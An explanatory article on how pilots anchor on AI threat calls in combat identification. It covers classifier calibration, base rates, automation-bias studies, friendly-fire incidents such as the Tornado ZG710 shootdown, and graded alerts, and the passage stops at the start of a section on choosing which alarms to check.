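# Showing pilots confidence and alternative identities to counter anchoring on AI threat calls

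## What goes wrong when a pilot sees a single AI threat call?

Combat identification means deciding whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral, and what type it is. For most of the history of air combat, pilots did this by eye. Missiles now reach well beyond visual range, so pilots often have to decide about an aircraft that appears only as radar returns and radio emissions, and software increasingly identifies the aircraft from those signals. A threat call is an AI classifier's statement of a contact's identity or hostility, shown to the pilot. An F-35 has already flown with such a classifier in a test called Project Overwatch.

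Mistakes in combat identification are an old problem. The Defense Science Board (1996), which advises the US Department of Defense, put friendly fire at 10 to 20% of casualties historically. It still happens between modern fighters. In March 2026 a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot may have misidentified three American F-15s and shot all three down, according to early findings summarised in Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026), which doesn't mention AI.

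A good classifier would prevent some of these errors. But when it misidentifies a contact, or identifies one correctly on weak evidence, a pilot who has already seen its definite call may give too little weight to later information.

### From radar return to symbol

A fighter's radar can supply the position, speed, height and heading of a contact 40 miles ahead. In an exchange called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), the fighter then sends a coded radio question, which a friendly aircraft with a working transponder answers. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, defines a successful exchange as one in which the target's reply identifies it as a friend. The Defense Science Board pointed out that a contact that does not reply is not a confirmed friend, but is not necessarily hostile either. It may be neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder.

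Other sensors add clues. Receivers on the fighter pick up the contact's radar and radio emissions. The spinning parts of the contact's engines also create a pattern in the radar echo that can reveal the type of aircraft. But the type doesn't always show which side the aircraft is on, since both sides in a regional war may fly the same Mirages or F-16s. Surveillance aircraft and ground controllers send more reports over the network.

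Software then fuses all this. *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* (Peri, 2001) describes a testbed that combines emissions data with target-recognition data to raise the confidence of an identification. The Defense Science Board describes a process in which each source has some probability of being right and fusion produces a statistical declaration of friendly, hostile, neutral or "don't know". The rules of engagement, which may include probability thresholds, turn that declaration into a decision to fire or hold. An AI classifier can fuse the data with a learned model and attach a probability to each candidate identity. If the display shows only the most probable identity, the pilot sees a single symbol.

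Showing only the most likely identity hides information the pilot needs to weigh new evidence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the classifier puts contact A at 62% hostile fighter, 27% friendly fighter and 11% airliner, and contact B at 97%, 2% and 1%. Both appear as the same red symbol. A controller then radios that a friendly flight is returning along that bearing. Suppose such a report is five times as likely if the contact is friendly as it is otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies the friendly probability by five and rescales the total to 100%. Contact A becomes 65% friendly and 30% hostile, while contact B is still 90% hostile. The report should reverse the pilot's view of A and barely change the view of B, but a pilot who sees two identical red symbols cannot tell which classification was less certain.

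The symbol also leaves out the second most likely identity and the evidence for the call. A "hostile" call based on one unanswered IFF query looks the same as one on which several sensors agree. If the display has no symbol for "don't know", it has to show a weak guess as a firmer call.

### Anchoring, automation bias and confirmation bias

Anchoring means considering later evidence but adjusting too little from the first answer seen, here the AI's call. Automation bias means using an automated aid's output in place of one's own check, so the pilot may never consider the later evidence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting errors into commission (acting on wrong advice) and omission (failing to act because no alert came). Confirmation bias affects which evidence people seek and how they interpret it. A pilot who already believes a contact is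 hostile looks for signs of hostility and explains away the rest. This can happen without a machine, since a morning briefing could create the same belief.

All of these can end in the same wrong decision, so an experiment that only counts wrong decisions cannot separate them. A common remedy is to record a person's judgment before and after the advice and compute how far it moved:

$$\text{share moved} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

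If a pilot thinks there is a 30% chance that a contact is hostile, sees the AI put it at 90%, and revises to 75%, the pilot has moved 45 of the 60 points toward the AI's estimate, a share of 0.75. A shift of this size does not by itself show bias, and it might even be too small if the classifier has sensors the pilot lacks.

To test for anchoring, experimenters show one group the call and then the raw evidence, and show another group the evidence and then the call. Both groups finish with the same information, so if each ends closer to whatever it saw first, the difference is due to anchoring. To test for automation bias, experimenters plant a few wrong calls that the available evidence plainly contradicts and compare people's errors with those of a group that had no aid. They must also log what people checked. To test for confirmation bias, they hold the call fixed and let people choose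 which source to consult next, to see whether they avoid sources that could prove the call wrong.

Measuring how good the final decisions are takes a separate vocabulary, which comes from signal detection theory.

| | Contact is hostile | Contact is not hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot treats it as hostile | Hit | False alarm |
| Pilot does not | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate alone is a poor score, because a pilot who calls every contact hostile gets 100%. Signal detection theory therefore separates sensitivity, how well someone tells hostile from non-hostile contacts, from response bias, a tendency to favor one answer regardless of the evidence. The usual formulas are $d' = z(H) - z(F)$ for sensitivity and $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$ for bias, where $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A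 negative $c$ means a bias toward answering "hostile".

A pilot with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 2 and a $c$ of zero. A pilot with 93% hits and 30% false alarms has about the same $d'$, but a $c$ of about −0.5. The second pilot gets more hits only because they are more willing to say "hostile". A new display can produce the same pattern, so a higher hit rate alone is weak evidence that the display helps.

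Which leaning is best depends on the fight. The Defense Science Board plotted a force's own casualties against how freely its rules allow it to shoot. Total casualties are lowest somewhere between very tight rules, which leave the enemy free to inflict losses, and very loose ones, which produce heavy friendly fire. Better identification reduces friendly fire under the same rules, so the commander can loosen them and lose fewer people overall.

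### The shootdown of Tornado ZG710

On 22 March 2003 a US Army Patriot battery, a ground-based air and missile defence unit, shot down RAF Tornado ZG710 as it returned to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is the official account.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, and its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The crew's radar display showed a symbol for such a missile heading directly at the battery. Patriot presents its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The classifier used programmed criteria rather than machine learning in the current sense, but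 the crew were in much the same position as a pilot who sees a single threat call.

The battery's crew could check very little. They interrogated the track for IFF and got no answer. Coalition aircraft used both an encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but it had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement. The Board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified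 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

But Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory study, reports that operational tests had already exposed the system's tendency to misclassify tracks, but operator training never covered this. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, one of them a Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley calls the operators' behaviour automation bias but traces it to design and training decisions made years earlier. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the largely automatic system was suited to heavy missile attacks but operated among some 41,000 coalition sorties and nine ballistic missile engagements, or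 more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

A better display could have addressed part of this failure. Showing the runner-up identity, perhaps "aircraft descending, no IFF reply", would have given the crew a specific alternative to consider. The crew may have read the lack of a reply as evidence of hostility, but a note that the battery had queried the aircraft in Mode 4 and not in Mode 1 would have shown that the check was incomplete. A warning that the classification might change within seconds would have given them a reason to use more of the minute they had.

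It is less clear that a confidence figure would have helped. The Board considered the missile criteria much too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado fit those criteria, so a percentage computed from them could well have been high.

The failed transponder, the missing codes, the absent radio equipment, the return route planned without regard to the Patriot batteries' positions, and the rules of engagement were also causes, and no display could have fixed them. People who think a missile is about to hit them also have reason to fire even when the probability is fairly modest, so a displayed confidence of 60% might not have stopped the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

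The same kind of mistake happened again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The investigation found that the jet had been misidentified as an anti-ship cruise missile (Air Force Times, 2025). In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy attributed the misidentification to a lack of joint training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion in the strike group.

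Teaching crews to distrust their systems would not solve the problem, because underreliance, the opposite error, also gets people killed. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

### How often do people follow the advice?

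Researchers cannot calculate the rate of automation bias from accident reports. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to measure it with a survey experiment on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the US). Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by visible features, and practised five times with feedback and no time limit. They then completed ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and parts of the aircraft hidden.

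After each answer, participants usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the source either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. Chance determined whether the recommendation was right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it. In a control condition, they received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

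Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That figure probably understates how much the advice influenced them. There were two possible answers and the aid was right at random half the time, so it would have agreed with the participant in about half the rounds. The rate in rounds where they disagreed could be up to twice as high.

Participants' background in AI and skill at the task affected how often they switched answers more than the survey's description of the AI did. Calling the algorithm well tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5. The predicted rate of switching on AI advice rose from 20% among people with the least background in AI to 25% in the middle of the range, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. People who got every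 practice round wrong switched on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with a perfect score.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about pilots is that participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a pilot with a threat call already on the display sees the advice first. The experiment therefore cannot measure anchoring on an AI's call, and its participants may well have anchored on their own first answer. Counting switches also misses partial shifts, so someone whose confidence in "enemy" fell from 95% to 55% would count as unmoved.

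Nor is a switch an error in itself. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, and a person in that position has good reason to listen to an aid with extensive testing behind it. (In the experiment the "well tested" aid was right no more often than the other one.)

The later study by Kahn and colleagues found that military cadets were less likely than civilians to follow the AI when it was wrong on easier rounds, where the picture contained enough to show the mistake. This counts against Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on such a task. The researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants of similar age and education. Their statistical model estimated that civilians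 had an 18.2% chance of following the AI's mistake on these rounds, and cadets an 8.3% chance. The raw figures, 9.0% and 3.9%, are lower because they also include rounds in which the AI was right.

Military education is one possible explanation. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, though the model adjusts for practice scores. The two surveys also took place three years apart, in 2022 and 2025. The cadets paid more attention to the aid's stated reliability, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested aid as for one still in testing.

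Kahn and colleagues count rejections of correct AI advice at similar rates in both groups, in 45.1% of the civilians' trials and 44.4% of the cadets'. But the totals behind these figures are about what one would get by counting every easier round with AI advice, so the "rejections" may include people who had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change.

My rough reading is that trained people probably follow wrong advice less than the public does, but still follow it some of the time. Neither study tested pilots or showed the AI's answer first.

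### Four ways to change what the pilot sees

Different interface techniques might help with different parts of the problem. A graded alert, or likelihood alert, replaces "threat" and "no threat" with three or more levels, so contacts A and B would no longer look the same when the evidence for one is stronger. A display of confidence and uncertainty goes further by giving the probability or its range, so the pilot can judge how much a later radio report should shift the call.

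Showing competing identities is meant to counter confirmation bias. A pilot who sees "friendly fighter, 27%" beside "hostile fighter, 62%" has a specific alternative to test and a reason to ask the controller about friendly traffic. Cognitive forcing changes when the call appears or what the pilot must do before accepting it, such as giving their own answer first, but not the content of the call. It targets anchoring and automation bias most directly, but it takes time, and the Patriot crew had only about a minute.

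## What does a target classifier's confidence mean, and when is it wrong?

Graded alerts, confidence displays and lists of competing identities all use the classifier's numbers and can't correct them when they are wrong. Confidence is the probability the classifier assigns to its answer in a given case. Whether contacts marked "hostile, 90%" are hostile nine times out of ten depends on how the developers trained and tested the classifier, what share of aircraft in the area are hostile, and whether the contacts resemble anything in the training data.

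### From scores to probabilities

A neural network, now the usual kind of classifier, first computes a raw score for each identity on its list. The scores can be of any size, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for identity $k$, and the sum runs over every identity on the list. Scores of 2.0 for a hostile fighter, 1.17 for a friendly fighter and 0.27 for an airliner give 62%, 27% and 11%, which are the figures for contact A in the earlier example. The largest, 62%, is the classifier's confidence.

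Softmax converts any set of scores into percentages that add up to 100%, so the total is not evidence that the percentages are right. Doubling all three scores keeps their order but raises the top percentage from 62% to 82%, and halving them lowers it to 48%.

Training sets the scale of the scores by adjusting the network to reduce a penalty, which shrinks as the network puts more probability on the correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain how this can produce overconfidence. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, raising the probabilities on those examples can still reduce the penalty, so training keeps raising them. A classifier can therefore become more accurate while its probabilities get worse. This happened in one of their training runs on small photographs, where the error rate on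 new images fell from 29% to 27% during that phase.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Formally, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{call is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A single call can't show whether "80%" was the right figure, so testers need many calls with known answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the calls into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

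$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of calls in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Here is an invented test of 200 calls:

| Calls in bin | Average confidence | Correct calls | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 60 | 75% | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 40 | 55% | 22 | 55% | 0 points |

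The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 9 points. But the top bin matters most to someone about to shoot, and one call in five there is wrong, while the stated confidence implies one in twenty. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 15 points here.

A classifier can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still be miscalibrated, because overconfident "hostile" calls and underconfident "friendly" calls in the same bin cancel out. Calibration also differs from sensitivity. If half of all contacts are hostile, a classifier that gives every contact a 50% chance of being hostile is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a pilot tell which contacts are hostile.

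The simplest correction is temperature scaling. Developers divide every score by one number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax, and they choose the $T$ that best fits a set of examples held back from training. A $T$ of 2 would lower the confidence for contact A from 62% to 48%. The order of the identities never changes, so accuracy stays the same. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, most networks started with an ECE between 4% and 10%. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the worst, a 110-layer network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%.

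This works only if the held-back examples come from the same distribution as the cases the classifier will later classify, an assumption Guo and colleagues state. Prediction sets, which are lists built to contain the true identity at a chosen rate, usually need a similar assumption. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data shifted.

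Ensembles are another remedy, but they take more computation. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and average their outputs. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer, but they may disagree on an unfamiliar input, which lowers the average confidence. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), two of whom work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, apply ensembles to military radar images. They point out that a few confidently wrong networks can skew a plain average, which gives a network that identifies some target correctly 20% of the time the same weight as one that does so 80% of the time. They therefore train another small network to weight the others, but this increases the risk of overfitting because it adds parameters to fit to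 the same scarce data.

### The base rate behind the number

Suppose a classifier flags 95% of hostile aircraft as hostile, and also flags 5% of all others. How often is a "hostile" call right? That depends on the base rate $b$, the share of contacts that are hostile before any evidence about a particular one comes in:

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95\,b}{0.95\,b + 0.05\,(1-b)}$$

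The classifier flags 95% of hostile aircraft and 5% of others, but how often its "hostile" calls are right also depends on how many contacts are hostile. If 1 contact in 20 is hostile, 1,000 contacts include 50 hostile aircraft and 950 others. The classifier flags an average of 47.5 from each group, so a "hostile" call is right 50% of the time. If 1 contact in 2 is hostile, the same classifier flags an average of 475 hostile aircraft and 25 others, so the call is right 95% of the time.

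A confidence figure in the cockpit reflects roughly the base rate of hostile aircraft in the training data, unless someone has corrected it. If the developers trained on equal numbers of hostile and other aircraft, a displayed 95% is right when half the contacts are hostile. A calibration test with the same even mix would confirm the 95%. On a patrol where 1 contact in 20 is hostile, the same evidence supports only 50%.

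The correction is easy once the base rate is known. The evidence multiplies the odds by 19, because 95% is 19 times 5%. Starting odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, and starting odds of 1 to 19 become even. The base rate is harder to know because it differs between sectors and may change within an hour. It can also be extreme, as it was for the Patriot batteries in Iraq, where there were 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At a similar base rate, this invented classifier's "hostile" calls would be right about once in 200.

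A display could state the base rate its percentage assumes, or show only the strength of the evidence ("19 times more likely if hostile") and let the pilot judge the base rate. If it shows only a percentage, the pilot can misjudge the threat in either direction. When most aircraft in the area are friendly, a pilot who takes a 95% based on balanced training data at face value will overestimate the threat. But if the percentage already accounts for the friendly aircraft, a pilot may lower it again for the same reason and underestimate the threat.

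### Noisy data and lack of knowledge

A classifier can be unsure because the signal is too noisy to separate the candidates or because the contact is unlike anything in the training data. These are known as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. *ELC* (Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos, 2026), a study of radar pulse classification with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, attributes the first to noise in the data and the second to the model's lack of knowledge, which more information could in principle reduce.

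A single softmax figure mixes the two. Several versions of a model can help separate them, with entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$\text{lack of knowledge} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})$$

Suppose two networks each put a contact at 50% hostile. Their average is also 50%, and the average and each network's own prediction have an entropy of 1 bit. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty is noise. If one network instead puts the contact at 98% hostile and the other at 2%, the average is still 50%, but each network's own entropy is only 0.14 bits. The remaining 0.86 bits reflect lack of knowledge. A pilot who sees "50%" in both cases can't tell that more radar time might resolve the first contact, while a different source, such as a controller, may be more useful for the second.

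Rabie and colleagues tested two such classifiers on synthetic radar pulses. One used the entropy calculation above. The other, ELC, includes a separate quantity for evidence that supports no particular class. Both could decline to answer when their uncertainty passed a threshold, set so that they answered about 80% of the time overall. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 decibels, where the noise is 100 times as powerful as the signal, declining to answer raised ELC's recall (here, the share of accepted pulses it labelled correctly) by up to 46% on one dataset. The entropy-based classifier gained 5 to 10% on that dataset at low signal strength. On the other dataset, the two gained up to 17% and 15%.

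These are good results for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer, though the researchers note that declining does not improve the underlying model. ELC's score is meant to measure lack of knowledge, but the largest gains came on noisy signals of known types. The test doesn't show that the score would rise for a type of pulse that was missing from training.

### How confidence fails in combat

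A classifier's confidence can mislead most plainly when an aircraft is not on its list of identities. Softmax divides 100% among the listed identities, so the aircraft still gets one of those names, possibly with high confidence. Flynn and colleagues write that overconfidence on unseen targets can make the outputs for known and unknown targets indistinguishable. Researchers call the remedy open-set recognition. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines it for drone radio signals as labeling known classes correctly and assigning everything else to "unknown".

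Recent systems tell known targets from unknown ones fairly well on test data. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) identifies targets from range profiles, one-dimensional radar echoes that show how a target reflects along the line of sight, while several kinds of jamming are present at once. The researchers tested it on simulated data for 12 aircraft classes and measured data for three target classes. In the open-set test, the network labelled 96.3% of known targets correctly. It scored 90.5% for telling known from unknown targets, where 50% is chance. If one picks a known and an unknown target at random, the system rates the unknown one as less familiar about nine times in ten. Being wrong the other one time in ten is serious if each error can end in a missile launch.

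Known aircraft can also look unfamiliar. A range profile changes with the angle from which the radar views the target, and *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026) found on three datasets that classifiers with information about this angle outperformed those without it. According to *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), a higher viewing angle shortens targets' shadows in radar images, which may shift their signatures away from those in training.

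A force can change its radio and radar emissions on purpose. It can switch a radar to a different pulse pattern, or keep some modes off the air in peacetime so that nobody records them. The classifiers of Rabie and colleagues can learn new pulses without losing the old ones, because the method reserves part of the network for each batch of learning. That helps once someone has recorded and labelled the new mode, but not at the first encounter.

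A transmitter's signal may look different from one day to the next. *BladeSEI* (2026) is a dataset for telling individual radar transmitters apart, with recordings of 12 emitters over several days on several receiver channels. Its first results, from one channel and one session, show that a classifier can separate all 12 when the signal is strong. The paper leaves performance across days, receivers and temperatures to future work, but a fighter would need a classifier that works across all three.

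More training data would help with most of this, but it is hard to get for enemy aircraft. Semafor's report on the F-35 test, *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026), notes that unfriendly countries hide their aircraft's capabilities, and that the resulting shortage of good data can make AI unreliable. Flynn and colleagues use simulated radar images to fill some of the gap, but warn that these don't follow the same distribution as measured ones. Scarce data also makes calibration harder. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares correction methods on a standard set of 3,671 radar images while shrinking the training set to as little as a tenth of its size. It reports that one established method does poorly with modern networks, especially when data are limited.

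Noise jamming obscures the signal, so a decent uncertainty estimate should rise. An opponent using deception instead sends a clean signal that resembles a known emitter's, and the better the imitation, the higher the classifier's confidence. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) includes spoofed and adversarial sources among the signals a detector should isolate, but its definition covers only signals that fall outside the features of known emitters, which would exclude a perfect copy. Calibration tests also assume that the test cases are typical of later ones, but an opponent who knows where the classifier fails will try to produce more of those cases.

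Uncertainty estimates are still mostly a research topic in automatic target recognition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, lists them as a future direction, along with ways to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It describes the current problem as "mismatched confidence and accuracy".

### The Air Force's overconfident targeting algorithm

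The best-known military example is an experimental US Air Force target recognition program that performed well under ideal conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (linked in Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest of 13 December 2021). The program's first data came from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for multiple missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right 90% of the time. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

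A gap of about 65 points is roughly four times the largest average error that Guo and colleagues measured before correction. Temperature scaling on images from the original sensor would not have revealed it. Developers could have used labelled images from the new sensor to lower the stated confidence toward 25%, but the program would still have been wrong three times in four.

Military Times later overstated the result somewhat, writing that the algorithm scored 25% "in real conditions". Simpson described a test in which the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed. He gave rounded figures in spoken remarks, and Defense One doesn't report the number of images or list the possible answers. The test is good evidence that a military classifier can be confidently wrong after a change of sensor and viewpoint, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens or how large the gap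 usually is. The targets were also missiles on the ground, not aircraft.

### Do people notice miscalibrated confidence?

People mostly can't tell when an AI's stated confidence is wrong if nobody tells them whether its calls were right. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) asked 126 people to say which of three US cities a photograph showed. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice rounds without feedback, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right.

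The ten-point overstatement was still harmful. The study's misuse rate, which measures how far people adopted wrong advice, was 41% with the overconfident AI and 28% with the calibrated one. Seeing the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 7.2 points when the AI was overconfident and by 11.9 points when it was calibrated. Understated confidence was about as harmful. People rejected more correct advice, and their accuracy rose by only 6.5 points.

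In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback during practice. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and misuse fell to 32%. But people also came to distrust the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected more of the correct ones. Their accuracy gain was 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2 without the warning. A warning label on a cockpit display could likewise reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

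With enough feedback, people can learn to correct for an AI's misstated confidence themselves. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge over 50 rounds whether an AI's answer to a dot-counting task was right, and told them after each round whether it was. The two sets of dots were equal in number, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. In the overconfident condition, an answer given with 75% confidence had roughly an even chance of being right. Participants in that condition improved from 55% correct in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten, about the same final level as those shown ordinary confidence figures.

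The researchers model this learning as an adjustment to the stated confidence $c$ that yields a perceived chance $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the stated confidence. Both shift after each surprise. With the study's average starting values, $b = 0.60$ and $w = 0.69$, a stated 90% becomes a perceived 89%. A typical newcomer would take the Air Force program's 90% almost at face value, though individuals varied widely.

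In another condition, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of participants failed to learn this, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. The miscalibration also stayed constant for all 50 rounds, whereas a classifier's overconfidence can differ between familiar and unfamiliar aircraft. A pilot may not learn for hours, if ever, whether a call was right. Simulator training could give quick feedback, but only on the errors its designers know about.

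A classifier's miscalibration may also distort a pilot's confidence in their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved toward the AI's stated confidence and could stay there after they stopped working with the AI. Immediate feedback reduced the effect.

### Can overstated confidence help?

Overstating confidence can improve people's decisions in some conditions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) deliberately exaggerated the confidence of reasonably well-calibrated advice, and people's final answers improved. Their tasks asked for a choice between two options, such as the period of a painting or the city in a photograph. Participants marked their answer and certainty on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then adjust their response.

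The researchers first collected data on how people use advice and found that participants changed their response only about half the time. They fitted a model to this data and used it to choose a new confidence scale. The new scale multiplied the log-odds of the original figure by one number and added another, so it never changed which answer the AI recommended but could make a low-confidence recommendation look confident. For example, an added constant of 1 raises 50% confidence to 73%. Other participants received either the original or the exaggerated advice. In a British sample, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5% on paintings and 1.7% on cities. Results from American participants were in the same direction on nearly all of four tasks.

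This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the AI's advantage over its users was much larger on paintings. People alone were right 64% of the time and the AI 90%, so people who ignored the advice were usually making a mistake, and anything that pushed them toward it helped. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the figures were 65% and 70%.

Whether exaggerated confidence helps or harms depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a task has two possible answers, a person is right 65% of the time, and the AI's errors are independent of the person's. When the two disagree, an AI with 90% accuracy is right in 83% of cases. At 70% accuracy, it is right in 56%, and at 25%, the Air Force program's figure after the change of sensor, in 15%. Exaggerated confidence makes people switch to the AI's answer more often at all three levels of accuracy. This helps a lot at 90% and does harm at 25%, and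 the pilot could not tell from the display which case applied.

Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or study how people adapt over time. Pilots who discovered the exaggeration might discount every confidence figure, as participants did after Li and colleagues warned them. The Vodrahalli method also treats the two kinds of error as equally costly, though the researchers note that developers could change this for high-risk uses. They acknowledge that the altered figures can mislead users and say the method is not currently suitable for practical use.

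## Do graded alerts work better than a single alarm?

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alerts, or likelihood alerts, as an alternative to alerts that show only "threat" or "no threat". A graded alert shows the pilot the classifier's approximate confidence as a color or a word instead of a percentage. In experiments, graded alerts have mostly helped busy people choose which alarms to look into, especially when real problems are rare. They have done little for people who could see the underlying data all along.

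### Several thresholds on one scale

A classifier can reduce its evidence about a contact to one number, such as the probability that the contact is hostile. For a binary alert, designers choose a single threshold, and every contact above it sets off the same alarm. Missing a real threat can do serious harm, so they usually set the threshold low and accept many false alarms. For a likelihood alert, they normally keep the low threshold and add one or more above it, which divides the alerts into stages. Each stage has its own predictive value, the probability that an alert at that stage is correct given the base rate of threats.

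Suppose that 50 of 1,000 contacts are hostile. These figures are invented:

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alert | 47 | 65 | 42% |
| Graded alert, upper stage | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Graded alert, lower stage | 17 | 60 | 22% |
| No alert (either type) | 3 | 885 | 0.3% |

The second threshold divides the 112 alerts into 35 that are usually right and 77 that are usually wrong. The pilot learns only which side of that threshold the score fell on. The radar has taken no new measurements, and the classifier is no better at telling hostile aircraft from others, since its sensitivity, $d'$, is about 3 at either threshold.

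A graded alert can still change what the pilot should do. Suppose the pilot has time to check only 56 of the 112 alerts, and each check shows whether the aircraft is hostile. A pilot who picks binary alerts at random will find 23 or 24 hostile aircraft on average. With the graded alert, the pilot can check all 35 upper-stage contacts first, use the other 21 checks on the lower stage, and find about 35 hostile aircraft.

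The stage also helps the pilot weigh later evidence, such as a controller's report that is five times as likely for a non-hostile contact as for a hostile one. After that report, the chance that the contact is hostile is 13% if the pilot knows only that there was an alert, 55% if the pilot knows it was upper-stage, and 5% if the pilot knows it was lower-stage.

Any error in the classifier's confidence numbers carries over into the alert stages. An overconfident classifier like the Air Force's targeting program would probably put many wrong calls in the top stage. A low base rate would also make top-stage alerts less reliable. If only 5 contacts in 1,000 were hostile, those alerts would be right 36% of the time.

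### Choosing which alarms to check

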